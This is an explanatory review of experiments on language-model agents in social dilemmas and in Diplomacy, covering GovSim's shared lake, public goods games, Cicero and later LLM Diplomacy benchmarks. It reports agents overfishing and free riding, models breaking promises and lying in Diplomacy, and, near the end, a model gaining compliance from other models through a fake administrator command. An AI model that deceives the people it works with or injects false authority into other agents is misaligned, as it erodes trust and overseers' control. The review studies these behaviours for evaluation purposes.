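People who share a natural resource have to limit what they take, rather than give something up as players do in a public goods game. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation of a shared resource in which five copies of a language model fish the same lake. At the start of each month, every agent privately chooses its catch. The simulation then reveals the catches, and the agents discuss them freely. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it does not recover. A run lasts at most 12 months.

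The sustainable catch is the most that the group can take without shrinking next month's stock. In a full lake it is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. A small excess is enough to ruin the lake. If each agent takes 12 tons, 40 remain and grow to 80. If each takes 12 again, 20 remain and grow to 40. In the third month there are too few fish for everyone to take 12, so each agent gets 8 and ends up with 32 tons in total. Taking 10 tons a month would have given each agent 120 over the year.

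Overfishing can still benefit one agent if the others cut their catch to make up for it. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons from a full lake while the other four take 10 each. To refill the lake, the group must cut the next month's catch from 50 tons to 30, or 6 each. Over the two months, the agent that overfished ends up with 6 tons more than if it had taken 10 like the others, and each of the others ends up with 4 tons less.

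GovSim scores a group on how many months the resource lasts, how much each agent gains in total, and equality, which is 100% when all agents have caught the same amount. Piatti and colleagues also ran the same scenario with shepherds on a pasture and with factories polluting a river, keeping the arithmetic identical. They wrote the instructions to avoid pushing the models towards greed or cooperation. They ran each model five times per scenario, or 15 times in all.

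| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average gain per agent | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66 | 94% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 59 | 91% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62 | 94% |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36 | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 32 | 91% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 of 15 | 1.0 | 20 | 91% |

Seven other models in the main comparison never lasted the 12 months either, and none of them averaged two months. Equality means little on its own, because Llama-3-70B's agents shared their catch almost as evenly as GPT-4o's but emptied the lake in a single month.

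### What the discussion and the hint did

When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion for the four models that had survived most often, overuse of the resource rose by 22%. In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. About 54% of the messages were negotiation, 45% shared information or proposed solutions, and very few were punishments or excuses.

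The weakest models could not have gained from talking, because they caught all the fish before their first discussion. Agents fish before they talk, and an average gain of exactly 20 tons means that these groups took all 100 tons in the first month.

The models' problem may have been poor foresight more than greed. On separate test questions about the simulation, the models that calculated sustainable catches more accurately also kept the resource alive longer. Even the best model chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time when it had to decide alone. But stronger models tend to be better at most things, so a correlation across models can't show that better arithmetic was the cause.

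Piatti and colleagues then tried a hint based on *universalization*, which means judging an action by asking "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent gained 29 more units.

The hint may have worked because it included the sustainable threshold, which the agents had been miscalculating, rather than because it prompted moral reasoning. A fairer test would compare it with a hint that gives only the number and another that only raises the question of what would happen if everyone did the same.

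A group's restraint was also fairly easy to upset. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to develop a norm before being joined by a fifth agent, which was told to maximise its own profit and not care about the others. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and equality from 94% to 72%. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch at first but cut back after the others talked to it.

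### GovSim with newer models

The models in that comparison are now more than two years old. Researchers have since used GovSim with newer ones, but mostly to study changes to the game. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined how relationships between agents affected groups of three and five agents running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) gives the groups leaders. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) drops the assumption that all agents have equal rights and lets one agent seize whatever is left in the pool.

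*Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version without the discussion or the universalization hint, in which the prompt tells each agent to maximise its harvest over the long run. A group that preserves the lake in this version has competently pursued an explicit goal, whereas a group in the 2024 version had to work out for itself that the lake was worth preserving. The survival rates from the two versions therefore measure different things and shouldn't be ranked together.

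*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews later experiments with public goods and coordination, and concludes that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. Capable models can fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by doing so.

### Models that reason and keep their points

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to work through a problem before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared them with ordinary models from the same four companies. In the public goods game, four players had 100 points each and could contribute all or nothing to a pot that doubled. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each chose whether to give 100 points to the other, who would receive double. Every game lasted one round, and each model played each game 100 times. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

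| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Public goods | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 and 20 | 95 and 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 and 2 | 96 and 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 and 93 | 100 and 96 |

OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models cooperate much less than their ordinary models, but the gap is small for Anthropic, so reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model much less cooperative. DeepSeek's ordinary model was already uncooperative.

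Two models from one company can also differ in many ways besides reasoning, so Li and Shirado tested GPT-4o alone, making it write out a fixed number of steps before choosing. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. Because these tests hold the model constant, they are better evidence than a comparison between models that deliberation itself matters. The reflection test is less conclusive, because asking a model to reconsider a choice between two options may imply that its first choice was wrong.

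Groups of four also played ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. (These figures seem to be a group's combined profit over keeping everything, because four full contributors would make 4,000.) Groups with two of each model earned less than all-GPT-4o groups, but within them o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding on it. GPT-4o then contributed less and o1 somewhat more, and cooperation settled below 50%.

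### Groups that could punish

People often sustain contributions to a public good by punishing free riders. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models that option. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens a round and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven are in one group, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its owner, so the incentive to keep it is stronger than with four players.

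Each round, the agents first chose between two groups, one of which let members reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one. A punishment cost one token and took three from the recipient. The agents could not talk, and the prompt did not suggest any goal.

| Player | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Chose the group with sanctions | Average payoff per round |
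|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

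In the 2006 experiment that the game is based on, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse.

The four ordinary models contributed more than the five reasoning ones, but the paper's subtitle, which calls reasoning models free riders, fits o1-mini and o1-preview much better than o3-mini. At medium effort, o3-mini never counted as a free rider. It consistently gave about half of its tokens, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute to following a rigid rule. o3-mini's contributions even rose with the amount of reasoning, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6. Because of the experiment's cost, o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini were each run only once, so their figures and this trend are uncertain.

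Payoffs also didn't follow contributions closely. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues calculate that each player earns 40 tokens if nobody contributes and 52 if everybody contributes everything (both figures include the tokens for sanctions). The high-effort o3-mini contributed more than half its tokens and earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed. This is probably because of punishment, since each punishment destroys four tokens, including its cost, whereas a reward only moves a token from one player to another. GPT-4o never punished, and it earned more than Llama despite contributing five fewer tokens.

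The models' explanations show that a high contribution can rest on a mistake. In one round, Llama-3.3-70B explained that contributing all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That is false unless other players respond to the contribution, though Llama also mentioned the rewards it might attract. The reasoning model o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff in a group without sanctions, which is right for a single round. Such explanations may not reveal what led to a choice, but if Llama's does, part of its generosity came from miscalculating its own payoff. Miscalculation may also have caused part of the overfishing in GovSim.

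DeepSeek-V3's results are a reason not to call any model cooperative in general. It never counted as a free rider in this game, but it contributed only 23 times out of 100 in Li and Shirado's one-round game. The two games differ in the number of rounds, whether sanctions are possible, whether players can contribute part of their money, and the wording. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered.

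### Ten rounds with one partner

Two-player games make it easier to see how a model responds to its partner. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models from 2023 or earlier play many kinds of two-player game, each for ten rounds, and told the players how many rounds there would be.

The models did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and related games, where GPT-4 earned 87% of the possible score. Akata and colleagues calculated this score by dividing a player's points by what it would have earned if both sides had played entirely in its favour, so the score does not measure cooperation. In their main Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 8 points if they cooperate and 5 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player therefore scores 100% by defecting against a cooperator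 in every round, and 80% if both players always cooperate.

GPT-4 was unforgiving in this game. Against a programmed partner that defected once and then always cooperated, it never cooperated again. When Akata and colleagues told it in advance what the partner would do, it defected in every round, which maximized its score. But like people, it began to forgive when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

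GPT-4 did worse in a coordination game, the Battle of the Sexes. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose football, the first gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. If they go to different places, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns.

Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two players' favourite options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two made the same choice in only half the rounds. Over ten rounds, that gives GPT-4 50 points and its partner 35, while taking turns would have given each of them 85. Unlike defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, always choosing its favourite lowered GPT-4's own score.

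When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, its predictions were correct from the fifth round on, but it didn't use them when choosing its own move. Asking it to predict first and then choose improved its coordination, including with human players, who were also more likely to think they were playing with a person. Step-by-step reasoning helped here but reduced cooperation in Li and Shirado's games, possibly because considering the partner's move leads to a better result for both players in the Battle of the Sexes, while in a one-round dilemma it leads to the conclusion that keeping the points always gives a player more.

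*FAIRGAME* (2025) repeated the Battle of the Sexes with later models. By the end of the game, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, but Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to coordinate.

### Unfamiliar partners: the Concordia contest

Most of these games pair a model with copies of itself or with a very simple program, but in everyday use an agent meets partners whose habits it doesn't know. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that tested how agents handle such partners. Concordia is a program in which language models act out stories in text and a "game master" decides what their actions lead to.

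All 25 teams had to use Google's small Gemma 2 model, and they wrote the code around it, such as the agent's memory and its way of preparing decisions. The agents played in five settings: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, playing small games on a reality show, deciding whether to join a strike, and negotiating an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders. The village alliance is a simpler version of the alliances in the board game Diplomacy. In the strike, everyone's wages rise if enough workers take part, but each worker earns more that day by going to work.

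The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones with partners they had not met. In some, most of the players were copies of the same agent and a few were outsiders, which showed whether the agent's way of cooperating still worked with outsiders who behaved differently. In others, a single agent had to fit into a group with its own established habits. Most of the partners were open to cooperation, but some were not, so an agent that cooperated with everybody could lose out.

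The agents averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five did clearly better than the contest's baseline, a "rational" agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion, negotiation, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion.

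Several teams said that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have been fitted too closely to those scenarios. If so, the low scores don't show the limit of what models could do. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced irrelevant text and, with nine billion parameters, was small even then. The contest is better evidence that a good score with familiar partners may not carry over to new ones, as happened when Liu and colleagues' trained buyer met a new seller.

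### Four reasons for a cooperative score

A model can contribute to a shared pot because the prompt tells it to, or because it tends to be generous without being asked. It may also recognise a famous game and repeat the answer from its training text, or calculate that cooperating will earn it more in later rounds. These four reasons produce the same score in one game, but they lead to different behaviour when researchers change the game.

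| Source of the behaviour | With changed payoffs | With new wording | With more rounds, or a hidden end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal in the prompt | Serves the stated goal | Changes if the goal goes | Depends on the goal |
| An unasked tendency | Changes little | Changes little | Changes little |
| Recognition of a known game | Keeps to the familiar answer | Changes if the disguise works | Follows the familiar answer for that version |
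| Strategy for long-run gain | Follows the incentives | Changes little | Cooperates more when the future counts for more |

A goal in the prompt is the easiest explanation to rule out, because researchers can omit it, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did. They then varied the payoffs and the wording for two models. Llama-3.3-70B contributed about 94% of its tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5, and also when the prompt described a "community project" with investments. This looks like a tendency the prompt didn't ask for, because a player seeking gain for itself or the group should have been more interested in contributing when the multiplier was higher.

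o1-mini remained a poor contributor under every multiplier, and contributed least (1.4 tokens) with the highest one. The community story cut its free riding from 69% to 46%. But the new prompt also invited the agent to consider the community's overall success, so it changed more than the wording and came close to suggesting a goal. Each of these variations had only one run.

Changing the payoffs would reveal more if it also changed the best choice. With four players and a multiplier of 5, every contributed token returns 1.25 to its owner, so even a selfish player should contribute everything. A model that still keeps its tokens is probably repeating what it has read about free riding. With a multiplier of 0.8, four players who contribute everything end with 16 tokens each instead of 20, so a model that still contributes loses tokens for both itself and the group. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues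 tested only multipliers that kept the original dilemma.

Akata and colleagues tried to keep models from recognising the games. They replaced the options with neutral letters, changed their order, paid in points, dollars or coins, and set the games in a cooking competition or a joint project. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and never learned to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes. It can't have been reacting to the names of the games alone, but a strong model could still recognise a Prisoner's Dilemma from its payoffs.

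*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) found that suitably calibrated models reproduced people's average behaviour in published experiments. The models might have learned this behaviour from reports of similar experiments, so the researchers also registered the models' predictions for games with payoffs that people had not yet been tested on. If people later behave as predicted, the models can't just have memorised the results.

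Hiding which round is last affects players' strategy. If both players know that the tenth round is the last, neither gains anything by cooperating in it, so both should defect. That makes cooperating in the ninth round pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Selfish players who know when the game ends, and expect each other to reason this way, will never cooperate.

If the game may always continue, cooperation can pay. Take Akata and colleagues' payoffs, a partner who cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards, and a probability *q* that another round follows. Cooperating throughout earns 8 / (1 − *q*) on average, while defecting throughout earns 10 in the first round and 5 in each later one. Cooperation is at least as good if

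8 / (1 − *q*) ≥ 10 + 5*q* / (1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be at least 0.4. A strategic model should therefore cooperate with this partner when another round is likely and defect when it is not. Li and Shirado hid the end of their repeated game, but they didn't compare it with a version in which the players knew it.

An average cooperation rate also omits the order of a player's moves, which can help identify the player's strategy. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* describes classifiers that recognise strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, such as always cooperating or copying the partner's last move. Both strategies give a cooperation rate of 100% against a cooperative partner, but only copying protects the player from a partner who defects.

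### Whether keeping the points is a failure

In Li and Shirado's one-round public goods game, a player earns 50 more points by keeping its 100 points than by contributing them, whatever the other three players do. There is no later round in which the others could reciprocate. If a user had asked her agent to earn as many points as possible, o1 would have made the better choice for her in 80 games out of 100 and GPT-4o in only four.

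However, the prompt set no such goal. It described the rules and said everything else was uncertain. Li and Shirado treat the low contributions as a lack of social intelligence, which they define as the ability to reach good outcomes through interaction with others. A single anonymous choice involves very little interaction, so it is a weak test of that ability. It shows what a model does when nobody has told it whose points count, a question on which reasonable people also disagree.

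The answer also depends on who is judging. When one company's model plays all four parts, the copies will mostly choose alike, so whoever trains the model is in effect choosing whether everyone gets 200 points or 100, and should prefer 200. A single user whose agent meets three strangers has no such influence over the group. The same question came up in Anthropic's book exchange, where agents accepted a worse swap so that everyone would get a book.

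Other results are failures even for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. When a group empties a lake in the first month, even its greediest member ends up with less than it could have gained with restraint. GPT-4 lost 35 points by refusing to take turns, and the high-effort o3-mini agents spent so much on punishing each other that they would have done better by contributing nothing.

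## Diplomacy: what the talk adds to the moves

GovSim's agents can agree on a fishing limit and then privately take more. The board game Diplomacy is also built around agreements that players can break. Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres on a map. Each turn they talk in private, two at a time, about anything they like, and then all submit their orders at once. Units can support another player's units, and a player usually needs this help to advance because the powers start out fairly evenly matched. A player with 18 centres wins, and if the players stop before then, the result depends on how many centres each holds. As in a social dilemma, two allies may both gain from a deal that each is tempted to break.

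Wording can matter a great deal in Diplomacy, whereas it has no effect in bargaining against a program that reacts only to prices. Researchers can also compare every promise with the order that follows. But a win alone doesn't show what the talk contributed, since the player may have won over neighbouring players or may just have moved its armies better.

### Cicero's plans and messages

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, a system from Meta in which a planner chooses the moves and a language model writes messages to fit them. The language model has 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and was trained on almost 13 million messages from 40,408 online games.

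The planner first predicts what the other players will do. It assumes that each player *i* picks a mix of possible moves, π, that maximises

*U* = *u*(π) − λ × *D*(π, τ)

Here *u* is how well the moves should turn out for that player, τ is what people tend to do in that position after that conversation, and *D* measures how far π departs from τ. Raising λ moves the prediction from pure self-interest towards ordinary human behaviour. Conversation affects the prediction through τ. If England promises to withdraw, τ shifts towards withdrawal, but the planner still calculates whether England would do better by attacking.

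Cicero then picks its own best reply using a much smaller λ, so people's messages affect what it expects them to do more than they affect its own moves.

Cicero's language model receives the planned moves for Cicero and its partner, called the *intent*, and turns them into a message, such as a request for support. Filters discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would probably hurt Cicero's position. Experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations and judged 93% consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% of messages from a version that received neither the intent nor the board state.

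In one of the paper's examples, Cicero plays France, offers England a truce, and chooses its moves based on England's reply. If England agrees, Cicero pulls back its fleet and moves its armies away from the coast. If England replies with hostility, Cicero attacks. If England agrees but also asks Cicero to vacate two centres, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are.

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games in an online league whose players didn't know that one of them was a program. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. The league tested the planner and the language model together, so these results don't measure how much the talk added.

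### From a message to a checkable promise

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether Cicero's communication was as good as its results. To compare chat with orders, they had annotators translate 8,878 utterances into *abstract meaning representation*, a notation that records who does what to whom, and trained a program to do the same for new messages. About half of the annotated utterances contained no information about moves.

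The group then had three records for each turn: the orders a player planned before talking, the moves mentioned in messages, and the orders finally submitted. People typed in their planned orders, while Cicero logged its own automatically.

A *broken commitment* is a move that a player said or agreed they would make but left out of their final orders. *Persuasion* succeeds when a player submits a move that wasn't in their original plan but that another player suggested to them. If Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and the fleet goes to Sweden, England has persuaded Germany.

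In one game, Germany asked France whether they could keep Burgundy, a territory near their border, clear of troops. France, played by a person, answered "Yes, we can do that," which committed France to keeping its units out of Burgundy that turn. France's final orders included a move to Burgundy, so the program recorded a broken commitment. Yet the French player had marked the message as truthful when sending it. The player may have changed their mind a few minutes later, and the orders alone don't show whether that happened or the message was a lie.

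The persuasion score doesn't count cases where one player talks another out of changing a plan, and it includes suggestions the other player would have thought of anyway or heard from a third player. It also doesn't measure whether the move helped the persuader.

### Better moves, weaker persuasion

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. They recruited the people from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. The people knew they would be playing with an AI but had to work out which powers it controlled. They also marked their own lies and the messages they believed to be lies.

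Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. It also averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven powers, from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

The communication scores favoured people:

| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
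|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages. People succeeded about twice as often as Cicero when the listener was a person, but the difference was small when the listener was Cicero.

Some of Cicero's weakness may have come from players' distrust. Players got steadily better at spotting it, and they suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Someone who has identified the bot may ignore a suggestion they would have taken from a person. The group could have tested this by passing some of Cicero's suggestions to players under a human's name.

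The figures for broken commitments are rough. When experts checked 4,792 messages, they agreed with only 20 of the program's 39 detections and found eight that the program had missed. If the program makes more errors on one side's messages than on the other's, the measured gap between people and Cicero could be wrong. The players' own annotations are firmer evidence that people did deceive. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies (about 5%) and 45 of their messages to each other (about 2%).

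Meta's team designed Cicero to base each message on the move it planned to make at that point. Cicero recomputed its plan after every message, so it could break a promise that was honest when sent, but nobody designed it to plan a lie. Its low rate of broken commitments is therefore better evidence of that design than of any inability to deceive, although Wongkamjan and colleagues present it as a difficulty that AI has with deception.

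A separate experiment tested more directly how much talk contributes. Seven copies of Cicero played each other 180 times, and in each game only three of them could send messages. In a third of the games the three wrote normally, in another third only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest the software replaced their messages with random ones from old games. Neither kind of real message produced significantly more centres than random messages. The better of the two, messages about moves only, added an estimated 0.2 centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), compared with 2.8 for playing France instead of Russia.

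So Cicero didn't need to talk when it played copies of itself. This makes sense, because each copy already has a good model of how the others will play. But the result tells us little about games against people, who might gang up on a silent neighbour. A more informative experiment would have Cicero play people with its messages switched off. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a milder version, in which Cicero could send only information about moves.

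Another Meta agent, Diplodocus, is further evidence that an agent can do well through moves alone. It was built for a version of the game without messages, and an expert player quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says that it "really pushed the skill ceiling". Given all this evidence, Cicero probably won mainly through better moves, though nobody has measured how much its messages helped against people.

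### General-purpose models at the same board

Cicero's designers built it only for Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program that lets ordinary language models play the game without special training. The program describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and has the models keep private notes between turns.

In the benchmark, the model under test always plays France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral, play the other powers. The players exchange three rounds of messages before each set of moves, and play stops in 1925. The score is the sum of the last year survived, the number of centres and a bonus for winning early. If years are counted from 1900, which fits the published scores, a France that survives to the end with 16 centres gets 25 + 16 = 41.

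Over 20 games, OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, Kimi-K2 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 39.5. The weakest model, Google's Gemma-3-12b, averaged 29.4. The top scores have margins of error of about three points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain.

Duffy and colleagues also had o3 and Kimi-K2 play without messages, and o3 led by 3.1 points (p = 0.021), compared with 0.65 (p = 0.79) when they could talk. The estimate with talk is so imprecise that the two leads may not really differ. The researchers' suggested explanation for the smaller lead is that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory, which would mean that talking well can lose a player centres. Another possibility is that Kimi-K2's messages helped it more than o3's messages helped o3.

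### Broken promises, or failed orders

Duffy and colleagues also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in France's messages, and a second judged from the next orders whether France had kept them. The average share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. These figures aren't comparable with the roughly 1% in the Cicero games, because that is a share of all messages, and most messages promised nothing.

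The share depended heavily on the kind of promise:

| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To join an attack | To support another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues read this pattern as a sign that the models understand which promises would limit their freedom most. A more mundane explanation is that the models most often broke promises that required them to act. A model can keep a promise of neutrality without doing anything in particular, but to keep a promise of support it must write a correct order that matches another player's move. Models had trouble with support orders, and the game rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders overall. The judge was told to count any failure to provide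 promised support as a broken promise, whatever the reason.

The judge also counted promises broadly, including suggestions beginning "Let's" or "We should". Its reliability is uncertain because the researchers compared GPT-4o's judgments only with its own at different settings. These matched 84% of the time on 50 messages, which doesn't show whether a person would agree with them.

The models' private notes could help to separate deceit from incompetence. After each negotiation, the program asks the model to record what it has agreed to and whether it intends to do it. If France promised support that never came, the promise was a lie if the notes show that France never meant to send it, but the failure was a mistake if they show that France meant to and its order was invalid. The published rates don't use the notes. Asking about intentions may itself encourage a model to consider breaking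 its word, so the rates might fall without the question.

### How much the prompt matters

Small models playing with the basic prompt often left their units where they were. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt in three steps, making it more aggressive each time, and in the final version they told the models that holding still meant a "0% WIN RATE". Hold orders fell from 59% of Mistral-Small's orders with the basic prompt to 24% with the final one. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three games out of ten with the basic prompt and nine out of ten with the most aggressive one.

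The gain came from instructions about moves, with no change of model. A low score in this game may therefore mean that the model didn't know how to play, which someone who sees only the final ranking could mistake for poor diplomacy. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) deals with this by first testing whether each model can play at all, without negotiation and against six powers that never move.

Results for newer models are sparse. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a third-party table, gives Gemini 3 Pro a normalised score of 60%, o3 58% and Claude Opus 4.5 57%, but each score combines talk and moves.

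In another war game, *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of models exchanged 1,804 messages but accepted only three of 46 ceasefire offers and one of 14 peace offers. Each game has only two players, though, so they have no third party to ally against. Peace also ends the game with one point each, while a win is worth three, so a model that expects to win is right to refuse it.

### Trust that pays off later

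All these methods check a message against orders from the same turn. Suppose France keeps three small promises to Germany over three years. In the fourth year Germany leaves its border unguarded, and France invades without having said anything about it. These methods would record three kept promises and no persuasion, although France's talk had made the attack possible.

Something similar happened in one of Duffy and colleagues' games. In autumn 1906 Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies. Italy did everything France asked, but France invaded anyway in spring 1908. Someone who checked only the next set of orders would not connect the invasion with the earlier talks. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which Claude Sonnet 4 likewise matched its actions to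 its signals early on, then went further than it had signaled as the conflict grew.

Cicero couldn't have planned anything like this through conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considered only how its messages would affect the current turn's moves, not its relationships over the rest of the game. The method used to score Cicero has the same limit, and it also misses promises that don't name a move. In one game, a human playing Italy falsely told Cicero, playing Turkey, that they were open to an alliance, and the scoring program found nothing to check because the message didn't name a move.

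Evidence from games between people hints that such talk matters. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to label eight kinds of talk in a large collection of online games. All eight correlated with gaining centres in the same year, most strongly discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). These correlations are weak, and the causation may be reversed, since a player who is doing well has more units to discuss and more neighbours who want to be friends. But eventual winners used more of these tactics than losers even when they held the same number of centres, which suggests that reverse causation is not the full explanation.

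Replaying games could measure the delayed effect of messages. Duffy and colleagues' program can restart a game from a chosen position and repeat a single phase up to 120 times. Researchers could have one power send its usual messages in half of the replays and bland ones in the other half, then continue each game for several years and compare the number of centres the power holds. This would take more computation, but it would capture the effects of grudges and of trust that takes years to bring gains.

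### Lying when the rules allow it

Diplomacy players know that the others may lie, so breaking a promise isn't cheating, and a player who never considers it may be playing badly. The same is true for the werewolves in Werewolf and for players of Blood on the Clocktower, a game that AI models play against each other in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026). The evil team in Blood on the Clocktower must invent a convincing story to protect its leader, so a model that refused to bluff would be failing at its assigned task.

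That is a good reason not to subtract points for lies when measuring how well a model pursues its goal within the rules, but it doesn't justify adding points for them. If a lie helped, the model's count of supply centres already reflects it. Cicero also did very well while being largely honest. Rewarding deception separately would favour a model that lies for no benefit.

A high score earned by lying is also weak evidence of how well the model would do in a job where people have to trust it. Cicero's league hid the players' names during games, so nobody could carry a grudge from one game to the next. An agent's user may also object to the lie itself, regardless of what it gained.

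Some of the deception in these experiments falls outside the game. Duffy and colleagues placed Turkey among six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small, and told it to improve its relations with them. Lies and apologies worked more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, but the largest shifts came from a fake administrator's command telling the other models to obey. The command exploits a weakness in how language models handle instructions and wouldn't work on a human opponent, so counting it as diplomacy would credit a model with social skill it hadn't used.

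Researchers could report both the centres a model wins and the promises it keeps, using its private plans to tell lies from changes of mind. A company choosing a model to play games might care only about the centres, while one choosing a negotiator would need both figures.
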